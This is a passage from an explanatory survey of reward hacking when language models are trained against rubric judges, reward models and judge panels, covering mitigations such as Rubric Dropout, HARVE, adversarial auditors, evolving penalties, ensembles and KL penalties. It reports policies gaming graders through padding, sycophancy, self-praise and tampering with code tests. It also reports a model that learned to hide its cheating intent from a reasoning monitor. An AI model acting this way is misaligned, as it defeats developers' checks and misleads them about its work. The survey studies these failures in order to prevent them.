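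The wrong acceptances fall into three groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some, as when a rubric asks for a drug and its dose and the answer names only the drug. In 35%, the judge read something into the answer that it did not state. In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but made a different or vaguer claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, so a stronger judge of the same kind is likely to make the same types of errors less often.

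Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then computed how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In the runs with the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the score given by GPT-4o-mini kept rising almost to the end.

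A better judge does not help when the rubric is incomplete. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when it judged without one. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points and lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

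A likely reason is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight went to things that an answer should contain, and less than 9% to checking that claims are true or that something is absent. Listing facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The trained policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones, so the rubric had brought back the old preference for length. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by training on reweighted rubrics. Rubrics for research plans could easily have the same gap, since a plan can contain a hypothesis, a baseline and a paragraph on limitations and still not be worth carrying out.

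### Which errors does a policy find first?

An ordinary judge has many biases acting at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted their own biases in CHERRL, the test environment described in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scores each answer with a rubric, and a second checks whether the answer has a particular irrelevant feature. If the feature is present, the policy gets a bonus of 0.5. The features tested were certain words, a blessing addressed to the reader, praise of the answer itself and a particular layout. Because the two judges' results are separate, it is easy to see when the policy starts pursuing the bonus.

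They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on two tasks, following instructions (VerInstruct) and answering medical questions (HealthBench). The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. It did not learn to use blessings in the instruction task or the layout in the medical task, perhaps because it rarely produced them there by chance.

The starting points of the six successful hacks differed widely. Wang, Hao and colleagues relate them to how strongly the feature was associated with successful answers in the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. They measure this with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it. A value of 1 means no association, and 0.5 means the feature's odds are half as high among successful answers as among unsuccessful ones.

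| Task | Planted bias | Early odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Early in training, the policy picked up features that did not harm the task. It took hundreds of steps longer to pick up those that came mostly with bad answers, plausibly because the part of the score that tracked answer quality penalised them. Six runs with one small policy are too few to confirm this, and self-praise may be slow to spread for some other reason. If the pattern is general, the first exploits to appear will be ones found in otherwise decent answers, where a reader is least likely to object to them.

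Policies usually exploited a bias quickly once they had found it. In five of the six runs, the feature became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps. The exception was the layout, which Qwen3-4B could produce only 66% of the time when told to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The size of the bonus did not affect the speed.

Training with the clean judge raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, the scores of some hacked policies barely fell. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the judge model there had the same biases that the policies had learned to exploit.

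They also built an agent that searches training logs for the onset of hacking by comparing early answers with late ones. It found all six onsets, and its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that looked at one step at a time missed three of the six. A single self-congratulating answer may look unremarkable, and the problem becomes visible only when such answers are common.

### Changing the rubric at every step

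A fixed rubric gives the policy a fixed target. Once a template satisfies "well organised", it earns that credit on every prompt and at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make the target less predictable by leaving out part of the rubric at random:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the judge grades each of them on every criterion.
2. The training program picks a random 30% or 50% of the criteria to ignore, always keeping at least three.
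3. Each answer's reward is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that it meets. All 16 answers face the same selection, since GRPO compares them with one another.
4. At the next training step, the program makes a new selection. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria and the program ignores five at random. An answer that beats its group on a single criterion, thanks to a template, loses its lead half the time. An answer that is ahead on six criteria always keeps some of its lead, because five omissions can't remove all six. On average, this dropout only scales every answer's advantage by the same factor, which GRPO's normalisation then cancels. But it also adds noise, which is greatest for answers whose lead rests on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method works, not a proof.

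In their experiments, GPT-4o-mini judged the policy during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, provided the gold score. Every 20 steps, both graded the policy on benchmarks it had not trained on. The proxy-gold gap is the difference between the two judges' scores. The overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the gold judge rejects. A gap that widens while the gold score falls is much better evidence of hacking than a constant gap, which could just mean that one judge is more lenient.

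Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on medical rubrics reached its highest gold score, 31.2%, at about step 240. The training judge's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two scores grew from 29 points to 44. On science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak. By then, every answer reached the maximum length, and most of the text was repeated headers and placeholder lists. The table compares these runs with runs at 50% dropout. Apart from the peaks, the figures are averages over steps 400 to 600.

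| | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 50% dropout | Science, no dropout | Science, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak gold score (%) | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Late gold score (%) | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Proxy-gold gap (points) | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Overclaim fraction (%) | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |

Dropout slows the decline but barely changes the peak. On science questions, a developer who stopped the run without dropout at its best point would have a better policy than one who trained with dropout to the end. Dropout is more useful to a developer who has no gold judge and so can't tell where the peak is. It also helped most on the kinds of criteria that shallow text is worst at meeting. At step 600, the science policy with 50% dropout met 56% of the criteria that asked for a comparison, against 42% without dropout. For criteria on limitations, the figures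 were 65% and 52%. Hardly any answers from either policy met a criterion that asked for a citation.

Rubrics often contain near-copies of the same criterion, which makes randomly omitting criteria less effective. If a requirement appears three times and each copy has a 50% chance of omission, all three are omitted in only 12.5% of steps. Block Dropout groups similar criteria and omits them together, so the requirement is absent in half of the steps. This raised gold scores further for every model size in both subjects. By contrast, a method that puts more weight on the criteria where answers differ most did worse than no intervention. Yang and colleagues suggest that those may be the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

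### Editing the reward model

Rubric Dropout spreads the pressure over all criteria without identifying which are faulty. HARVE, the method of Liu, Bo and colleagues, removes particular faults from a trained reward model. The model scores each answer by turning it into a long list of numbers, multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. HARVE changes only these weights, which are called the reward head.

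HARVE starts from pairs of a good answer and a "hacked" one, and keeps those in which the reward model scores the hacked answer higher. The average difference between the lists of numbers representing the two answers gives a direction that stands for the fault. HARVE then subtracts the part of the reward head that points in this direction, multiplied by a strength α. Suppose the score is 2 × usefulness + 1 × confident tone, and the selected pairs differ only in tone. With α = 1, the weight on tone drops to zero. With α = 1.25, it becomes −0.25, and the model marks confident answers down. Liu, Bo and colleagues chose values between 1.1 and 2.5 for their eight reward models, so all the edited models penalise the pattern instead of ignoring it.

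One benchmark for reward models contains 1,203 pairs of answers to questions on law and policy, covering 13 kinds of fault. Lawyers wrote or revised the good answers, and a language model rewrote each one at about the same length with a single fault, such as a made-up authority or a missing step in the argument. Another fault, the removal of caveats, matters for research writing, and one reward model scored the version without caveats at least as high as the good answer in 79% of those pairs.

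For each reward model, HARVE targeted the three or four kinds of fault that the model handled worst. On new pairs with the same faults, the share of correct choices rose by between 15 and 36 percentage points. On faults that HARVE had not targeted, five models improved by up to 4.4 points and three got worse by up to 1.9, so the repair is quite specific. Results look better on RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, where seven of the eight models improved, one of them by 21 points. But Liu, Bo and colleagues took RM-Bench scores into account when choosing α, so it was not a fully independent test. They also did not train any policy against an edited reward model, so it is unknown whether a policy would just learn to exploit a different fault.

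### Training an adversary to find errors

HARVE needs a collection of known faults. Beigi and colleagues instead train a policy, the Hacker, to discover faults by seeking high scores from a fixed reward model. A small network, the Auditor, learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from genuine answers. The Hacker loses reward whenever the Auditor detects an exploit, so the two improve by competing. Like HARVE, the Auditor uses the numbers from which the reward model computes its score, not the answers themselves.

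In a second stage, the Auditor stops learning and an ordinary policy starts training. The policy's reward is the reward model's score multiplied by a power of the Auditor's confidence that the answer is genuine. In a test with high-scoring answers, that confidence averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits, although the reward model scored the two groups almost equally. If the power is 2, an answer with a confidence of 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, and one with 0.21 keeps 4%. This only makes sense for positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a number below 1 raises it.

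With Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced sycophancy from 68% to 36%, close to the 34% before training, while helpfulness fell by less than one point. Average length fell from 341 tokens to 157. In a programming task where a policy can cheat by hard-coding the expected outputs or tampering with the tests, cheating fell from 57% to 18%, and the share of problems solved on hidden tests rose slightly. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's exploits helped less, leaving sycophancy at 43% and cheating at 32%.

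Beigi and colleagues tested the Auditor on errors it had never seen. Its protection extended to similar errors but was weaker for less similar ones. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut the average length from 347 tokens to 178, almost as much as one trained on length. The Auditor trained on length also cut sycophancy, from 72% to 42%. But the sycophancy Auditor reduced cheating in code only from 61% to 48%, while one trained on code reduced it to 20%.

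The method also needs reliable examples of genuine quality. Beigi and colleagues took preferred answers from the preference data and checked them against a measure of true performance for each task. Hidden tests provide this measure for code, but research ideas have nothing comparable during training. If reviewers themselves overrate bold claims, the Auditor will learn to count them as genuine quality.

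### Penalties that change during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize, a method that looks for errors throughout training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers and their scores. It searches for undesirable behaviours that the reward model seems to encourage, and can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model then checks every answer against the list, and each match lowers the answer's score by half a point. Dynalize removes a penalty once the policy no longer triggers it.

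The experiments with Dynalize used a 35-billion-parameter policy that wrote either replies to counselling patients or short stories. When trained on the reward model alone, the policy came to begin about 60% of its counselling replies with "Okay" and to use the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt. Its score on MindEval, a benchmark for mental health support, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, compared with 3.92 and 3.80 with Dynalize. For stories, Dynalize raised the final benchmark score from 54.8 to 60.5. Unlike Rubric Dropout, it improved the peak score as well as the final one.

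GLM 5.2, the language model that proposed the penalties, also graded the main MindEval results. This could have favoured policies that avoid whatever GLM 5.2 grades poorly. But when Kimi K3 graded the same comparison, the final gap was slightly larger, at 4.06 compared with 3.54 under GLM 5.2.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to fix the reward model permanently. They added about 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so, each pairing a high-scoring answer free of the discovered habits with an answer that showed at least one of them. The retrained reward model's accuracy on test data was 78.6%, against 78.5% before. A policy trained against it still overoptimised, mostly through different habits. This is the most direct evidence here that removing known errors does not make a judge safe to optimise against, and a reason to be cautious about any repair that developers apply once, before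 training starts.

Dynalize has no fixed list of errors, so it can suppress new habits, but only once they are visible in a sample of answers. A habit of inventing plausible experimental results would be much harder to notice than one of starting with "Okay", because each invented result is different.

### When a penalty teaches concealment

A judge can penalise only what it detects, so a policy can escape the penalty by giving up the behaviour or by making it harder to detect. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, observed the second outcome in an experiment at OpenAI. They trained a policy on programming tasks while another language model read the reasoning it wrote before answering and penalised signs that it meant to cheat. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the policy learned to keep its intention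 out of its written reasoning and still cheated at a substantial rate.

A judge of research creates a similar incentive if it marks a paper down for admitting that an experiment failed or that the analysis changed halfway through. The easiest way to raise the score is to leave the admission out, which makes the paper less informative to later readers. Baker and colleagues advise developers not to put strong training pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning. This keeps the reasoning useful for detecting cheating, but developers then have to discourage the cheating in some other way.

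## Do several reward models together resist exploitation better than one?

Several reward models together usually resist exploitation better than one, but only where their errors differ. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models or judges into one. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can score unfamiliar outputs differently, so disagreement between them is a sign that the ensemble lacks evidence. A developer can lower the score when the models disagree. Unlike a length penalty, this doesn't require the developer to identify the error first.

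### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores r₁ to r_k of k reward models:

$$\text{mean: } \bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i \qquad \text{minimum: } \min_i r_i \qquad \text{variance rule: } \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

The coefficient λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an output. In the invented example below, three reward models score an honest answer, a padded answer that only the third model marks down, and an answer that exploits a bias all three share.

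| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance rule (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 0.60, 0.55, 0.58 | 0.577 | 0.55 | 0.576 |
| B, padded | 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 | 0.683 | 0.20 | 0.566 |
| C, exploits a shared bias | 0.90, 0.92, 0.88 | 0.900 | 0.88 | 0.900 |

Between A and B, the mean picks B, while the minimum and the variance rule pick A. Once C is available, every rule picks C. The members agree even more closely about C than about A, so there is no disagreement to penalise.

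A scores only slightly higher than B under the variance rule, and at λ = 0.5 B would score higher. A good value of λ also depends on the scale of the scores, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies the mean by ten but the variance by a hundred.

Taking the minimum score requires no coefficient, but the ensemble members must share a zero point, which ordinary reward models lack. If one model scored everything three points lower than the others, it would supply the minimum almost every time, and the ensemble would in effect be a single reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each labelled pair towards zero.

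Both cautious rules can also give low scores to good work that is unusual. A new kind of research plan might score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40 because one member was trained on few plans like it. The minimum rule would rank that plan below answer A.

### Why adding members stops helping

Suppose that each model's error has variance s², and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The sum of k errors then has k variance terms of s² and k(k − 1) covariance terms of ρs². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the mean error:

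$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

When ρ is positive, each error behaves like the sum of a shared part with variance ρs² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)s². Averaging shrinks only the private part, so the variance of the averaged error never falls below ρs². At ρ = 0.4, averaging five models leaves 52% of a single model's error variance, and averaging a thousand still leaves 40%. A policy can therefore keep exploiting the shared errors even after averaging has removed most of the private ones.

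Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a matching result for a policy that is exactly optimal for the mean score of n reward models drawn at random from one training process. As n grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy optimised for the average of all reward models the process could produce, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If that average is correct, the policy becomes as good as one trained on the true reward, but if it is biased, adding models only brings the policy closer to the one that best exploits the bias.

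The guarantee also weakens as optimisation gets stronger. For scores between −1 and 1, the constant that multiplies the bound can reach about 7 when the KL coefficient β is 1, and almost five billion when β is 0.1. These are worst cases, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments on ensembles.

### Ensembles under random label noise

Coste and colleagues ran these experiments in the synthetic setting, where a larger gold model stands in for people. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members with the same pretraining, data and settings, but different random seeds, which set the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training data. They ran one version with clean labels and another with 25% of the labels flipped, because human labellers disagree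 roughly that often.

They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules beat the average single reward model's final gold score, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, overoptimisation still occurred under the mean, but not under the minimum or the variance rule.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered its final score.

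Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance among their scores grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy optimised the mean score, but by only about 20% under the variance rule. This fits the idea that optimising the mean lets a policy drift towards outputs that some members badly overrate. Going from three members to four improved results noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little. Ensembles still helped when the reward models were almost as large as the policy.

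The random label noise probably makes ensembles look better than they would with human labels. Human mistakes often follow a pattern that all five members can learn, such as a preference for longer answers, while randomly flipped labels have no such pattern.

### Different pretraining, same bad habits

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks, and also varied the pretraining of their reward models. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text they learned from. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for every task and size. This let them build ensembles of five whose members differed in pretraining, or only in fine-tuning.

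The 25 models performed similarly on ordinary test data. The largest ones predicted preferences between summaries with 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across models. But when two of them picked the best of 16 summaries, they agreed only 40% of the time if their pretraining differed, and 57% of the time if it was the same. Reward models that share pretraining also gave each other's top-ranked outputs higher scores than reward models with different pretraining did, so they are poor at detecting each other's errors.

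The table shows how often best-of-n selection with the largest reward models beat the policy's unselected outputs, using n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for a helpful assistant's replies. An even larger reward model judged the comparisons.

| Reward model | Win rate, summaries (%) | Win rate, assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, minimum | 86.8 | 78.8 |
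| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3 | 79.2 |

Varying the pretraining helped more than varying only the fine-tuning. Taking the minimum of the members' scores did worse here than taking the mean, except with the smallest reward models on summaries, where it did slightly better. This exception may explain why Coste and colleagues found otherwise, since their reward models were mostly small and learned from noisy labels. The minimum is most useful when individual members are often badly wrong, and it discards useful information when they aren't.

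A larger reward model was used to judge policies trained with reinforcement learning. Its scores eventually fell for many policies trained on a single reward model. For policies trained on ensembles whose members differed in pretraining, its scores fell only when the members were the smallest reward models. But the larger model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead judged the policies with PaLM 2, which had not been trained on that data, they found more reward hacking.

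They also looked for habits that survived even in ensembles with varied pretraining, and found five:

- The assistant put its replies into list form. The share of replies with lists rose to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied from the post in passages twice as long.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
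- The news summaries also left out numbers, which makes them harder to fault for accuracy but less informative.

The lists are the most worrying case because they were about equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so the labels gave no obvious reason to favour them. Even so, three of the five members led their own policies into the habit of writing lists, and so did the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs in the data, but show too little uncertainty far from it, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Training pushes the policy into that region, where the members' disagreement is least reliable as a warning to the developer.

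### Cheaper ensembles

A full ensemble keeps k reward models in memory and runs all of them on every output. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) instead uses one reward model with three final layers, or heads. The rest of the network, called the backbone, processes each output once. Each head then computes its own score from the result, and the policy receives the lowest of the three.

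With a policy and reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, this gave gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models, and both beat ordinary PPO. It also needed only one pass over the preference data, while Ahmed and colleagues trained each separate model for three passes. They justified using three members by saying that earlier work had found no gain from more, but Coste and colleagues report a gain from adding a fourth.

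Heads on a shared backbone can differ only in how they weight the features it detects. If the backbone represents a padded argument and a thorough one in the same way, each head will give both the same score. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a related method, BRME, which adds a second training phase so that the spread of the heads' scores reflects their confidence. That could improve the uncertainty estimate, but the heads would still depend on the same backbone.

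Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, merge several reward models into one by averaging their weights. They fine-tune each model from the same pretrained model, varying the data order, learning rate and other settings. The merged model takes no more compute to run than any one of its members.

In summarising Reddit posts, a policy trained against a reward model made by averaging the weights of six others beat a policy trained against the best individual one in 79.4% of comparisons. The language model that judged these comparisons had also labelled the reward models' training data, so the win rate doesn't measure errors that come from the labels. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse in quality but did not raise its peak. Weight averaging also did better than averaging the scores of two separate models, but Ramé and colleagues did not test averaging the scores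 of more than two because it required too much computation.

Ramé and colleagues use a simplified model to explain the advantage of averaging reward models' weights over averaging their scores. If each training run learns to use some feature with probability p, averaging scores gives that feature a weight proportional to p, while averaging weights makes it proportional to p². A feature that one run in five learns therefore gets a weight of 0.2 when scores are averaged and 0.04 when weights are averaged. This helps with random label errors, which different runs memorise in different ways. When Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble that averaged scores.

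Neither method reduces the weight of a feature that every run learns. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member scores summaries mainly by length, the averaged model probably will too. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested this kind of failure with WARM, RRM and a third robust reward model, and all three scored biased answers higher than unbiased ones. PPO made biased answers more common with all three, and the increase was fastest with WARM.

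Weight averaging has two further drawbacks. It works only if the members share their pretraining, which rules out the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. It also produces a single score, so a developer can't see where the members disagree.

### Panels from different developers

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested judges that differed in more than their random seeds. They were nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common human label counted as correct.

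Kohli converts the correlation between the judges' errors into a number of effective votes:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

This is the variance formula in another form, since the mean of k correlated judges has the same error variance as the mean of k_eff independent ones. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the equivalent number above about 2.6.

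The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single judge scored 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and 9% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong. Training a policy against such a panel would reward it for producing more cases like those 51.

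Ambiguity can't explain all of the correlation between these errors, though some may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since people disagreed about many of the items. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, the panel was worth 2.0 votes, and the best judge beat it by 95.5% to 92.7%. Asking the judges to reason step by step on the original task increased the correlation between their errors.

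Errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same developer (about 0.44) than between judges from different developers (about 0.39). The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. By the same formula, three judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 1.7 independent votes. The panel of three newer models that Mahmoud and colleagues used as a gold standard may therefore offer less independent confirmation than its size suggests.

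*SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel of language models to check product labels for online shops, also found that correlated errors limit what a panel adds. Its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet together they beat every individual judge, whereas Kohli's panel was too correlated to improve on its best member. Error correlations in *SynthAVE* averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for an existing judge. A developer can't identify the best judge without correct answers to test against, so a panel may still be a sensible choice when there are none, even if it doesn't beat its best member.

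### Unequal weights

If some judges are better than others, or repeat one another's errors, a developer can give them different weights. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) applies this method to a pool of language models. Each model scores an answer by the average log-probability it gives to the answer's tokens, and the pool's score is a weighted sum of these scores. An algorithm adjusts the weights to raise accuracy on a small set of questions with known answers. A weight can be negative, which is useful when a model is wrong more often than chance.

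In their theory, if judges each choose correctly between two answers 84% of the time, and their scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.4, four judges together reach 91% accuracy. Adding more judges cannot raise it above about 94%.

In the experiment, one of four small models wrote up to 200 answers to each school mathematics problem, and the pool selected among them. The algorithm set the weights using 200 problems, and Wang and colleagues tested them on another 1,119. Gemma-3-1B's accuracy was 43.7% without selection. Equal weights raised it to 55.5%, and choosing the highest-scoring answer under calibrated weights raised it to 62.8%. The best of the simpler scoring methods, which included using one model's score alone, reached 59.4%. When the strongest model, Phi-3.5-mini, wrote the answers, all these methods reached about 84%, within a point of one another.

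Much of the benefit seems to come from weighting the best judge most heavily. With Gemma-3-1B as the writer, Phi-3.5-mini received a weight of 33.9, while the other three judges received between about 0 and 10. Setting the weights directly from the measured correlations was less reliable. For Gemma-3-1B, this gave 43.4%, no better than not selecting at all. Kohli also found mixed results, with correlation-based weights helping on RewardBench but doing worse than a simple majority vote on another dataset. For research plans, there is also no answer key from which to learn the weights.

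### When is the diversity real?

An ensemble is usefully diverse if its members' errors on the policy's own outputs have low correlation. Different names, seeds or prompts do not guarantee this, and neither does disagreement on ordinary test data. Agreement is just as hard to interpret. In the example with three answers, the members agreed closely about both the honest answer and the one that exploited their shared bias, so the two could be distinguished only by a judgement from outside the ensemble.

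In Kohli's data, the estimate of effective votes stabilised after about 200 items. A developer could therefore take a few hundred outputs from the current policy, have them reliably judged and compute the correlation. This is easy for school mathematics, but for research plans it could require 200 expert reviews, and the developer would have to repeat the check as the policy changes.

Greater diversity usually costs more:

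| What differs between the members | What they still share | Cost with k members |
|---|---|---|
| Final heads | Backbone, preference labels | Little more than one model |
| Fine-tuning, with weights then averaged | Pretraining, preference labels | k fine-tuning runs, but one model to run |
| Fine-tuning, with scores combined | Pretraining, preference labels | k fine-tuning runs and k models to run |
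| Pretraining | Architecture, preference labels | k pretraining runs and k models to run |
| Developer | Probably much of their training text | k models to run, at each developer's price |

The compute needed to run the judges grows quickly in reinforcement learning. With 64 outputs per prompt, as in *DeepSeekMath*, a panel of five has to produce 320 scores for each prompt at every step. If each output is a full research paper, that may take too much compute to be practical. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models, so others don't have to pretrain their own, but those models are far smaller than current ones.

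Diversity can also reduce accuracy. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the panel's effective votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Adding weaker judges may make the errors more varied, but weaker judges also vote wrongly more often. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the panel more accurate.

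## How far do conservative objectives protect quality?

Conservative objectives are good at stopping a policy from getting worse, but they seldom improve its best version much. They discount high scores where the judge has little evidence or the policy has drifted far from the reference model. The most common is the KL penalty, and several newer ones are designed to fix its weaknesses.

### How β limits a wrongly high score

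The best policy under the KL penalty follows from one substitution. For a given prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

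The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Suppose the reference model writes an honest answer 99.9% of the time, and the judge correctly scores it 1. The other 0.1% of the time it invents a result, which is worthless but gets a 3. Optimisation multiplies the odds of the invented result by exp(2/β):

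| β | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the invented result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.2% |
| 0.25 | 2,981 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 485 million | over 99.99% |

The two answers become equally likely at β = 2/log(999), or about 0.29. A safe β therefore depends on how rare the exploit is and how much the judge overrates it, neither of which the developer knows. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can also fail completely when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed.

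Developers usually spread the penalty over the output. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, which penalises each token by β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The reward model's score is added only at the end.

### Is the penalty more than early stopping?

Gao and colleagues trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters under KL penalties of several strengths. At any KL divergence, the gold score was the same regardless of the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner, at a point that an unpenalised run would also have passed through. The gap between proxy and gold scores was larger with a penalty, so they left the penalty out of their other reinforcement learning runs. They warn that the result could be sensitive to the training settings.

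Later results are mostly similar. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies for up to 1,200 steps against judges trained to imitate a gold judge. They saw no improvement from a KL penalty and left it out by default. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping training when a detector signalled reward hacking gave a 7-billion-parameter model a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4, than training it with a KL penalty did.

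In one apparent exception, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got a higher win rate when they raised the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. But they compared the runs after equal amounts of training, by which point the more heavily penalised policy would normally have drifted less, so early stopping could have produced the same gain.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) suggest penalising the squared size of the gradient instead of drift. The gradient measures how steeply the average score changes with the policy's parameters, so the penalty steers training towards flatter regions. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy score. For instance, a judge may accept a wrong answer in one format but reject the same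 answer in a slightly different one.

The new penalty beat a KL penalty on several tasks, including a summarising task judged by GPT and mathematics problems judged by a language model. In one of the mathematics runs without the new penalty, the true score collapsed just as the gradient grew, even though the judge had been given the correct answers. The supporting proof covers continuous actions rather than text, and it doesn't rule out exploits in flat regions. For example, a judge that gives every longer answer a slightly higher score could be exploited this way.

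### Pessimism about the judge

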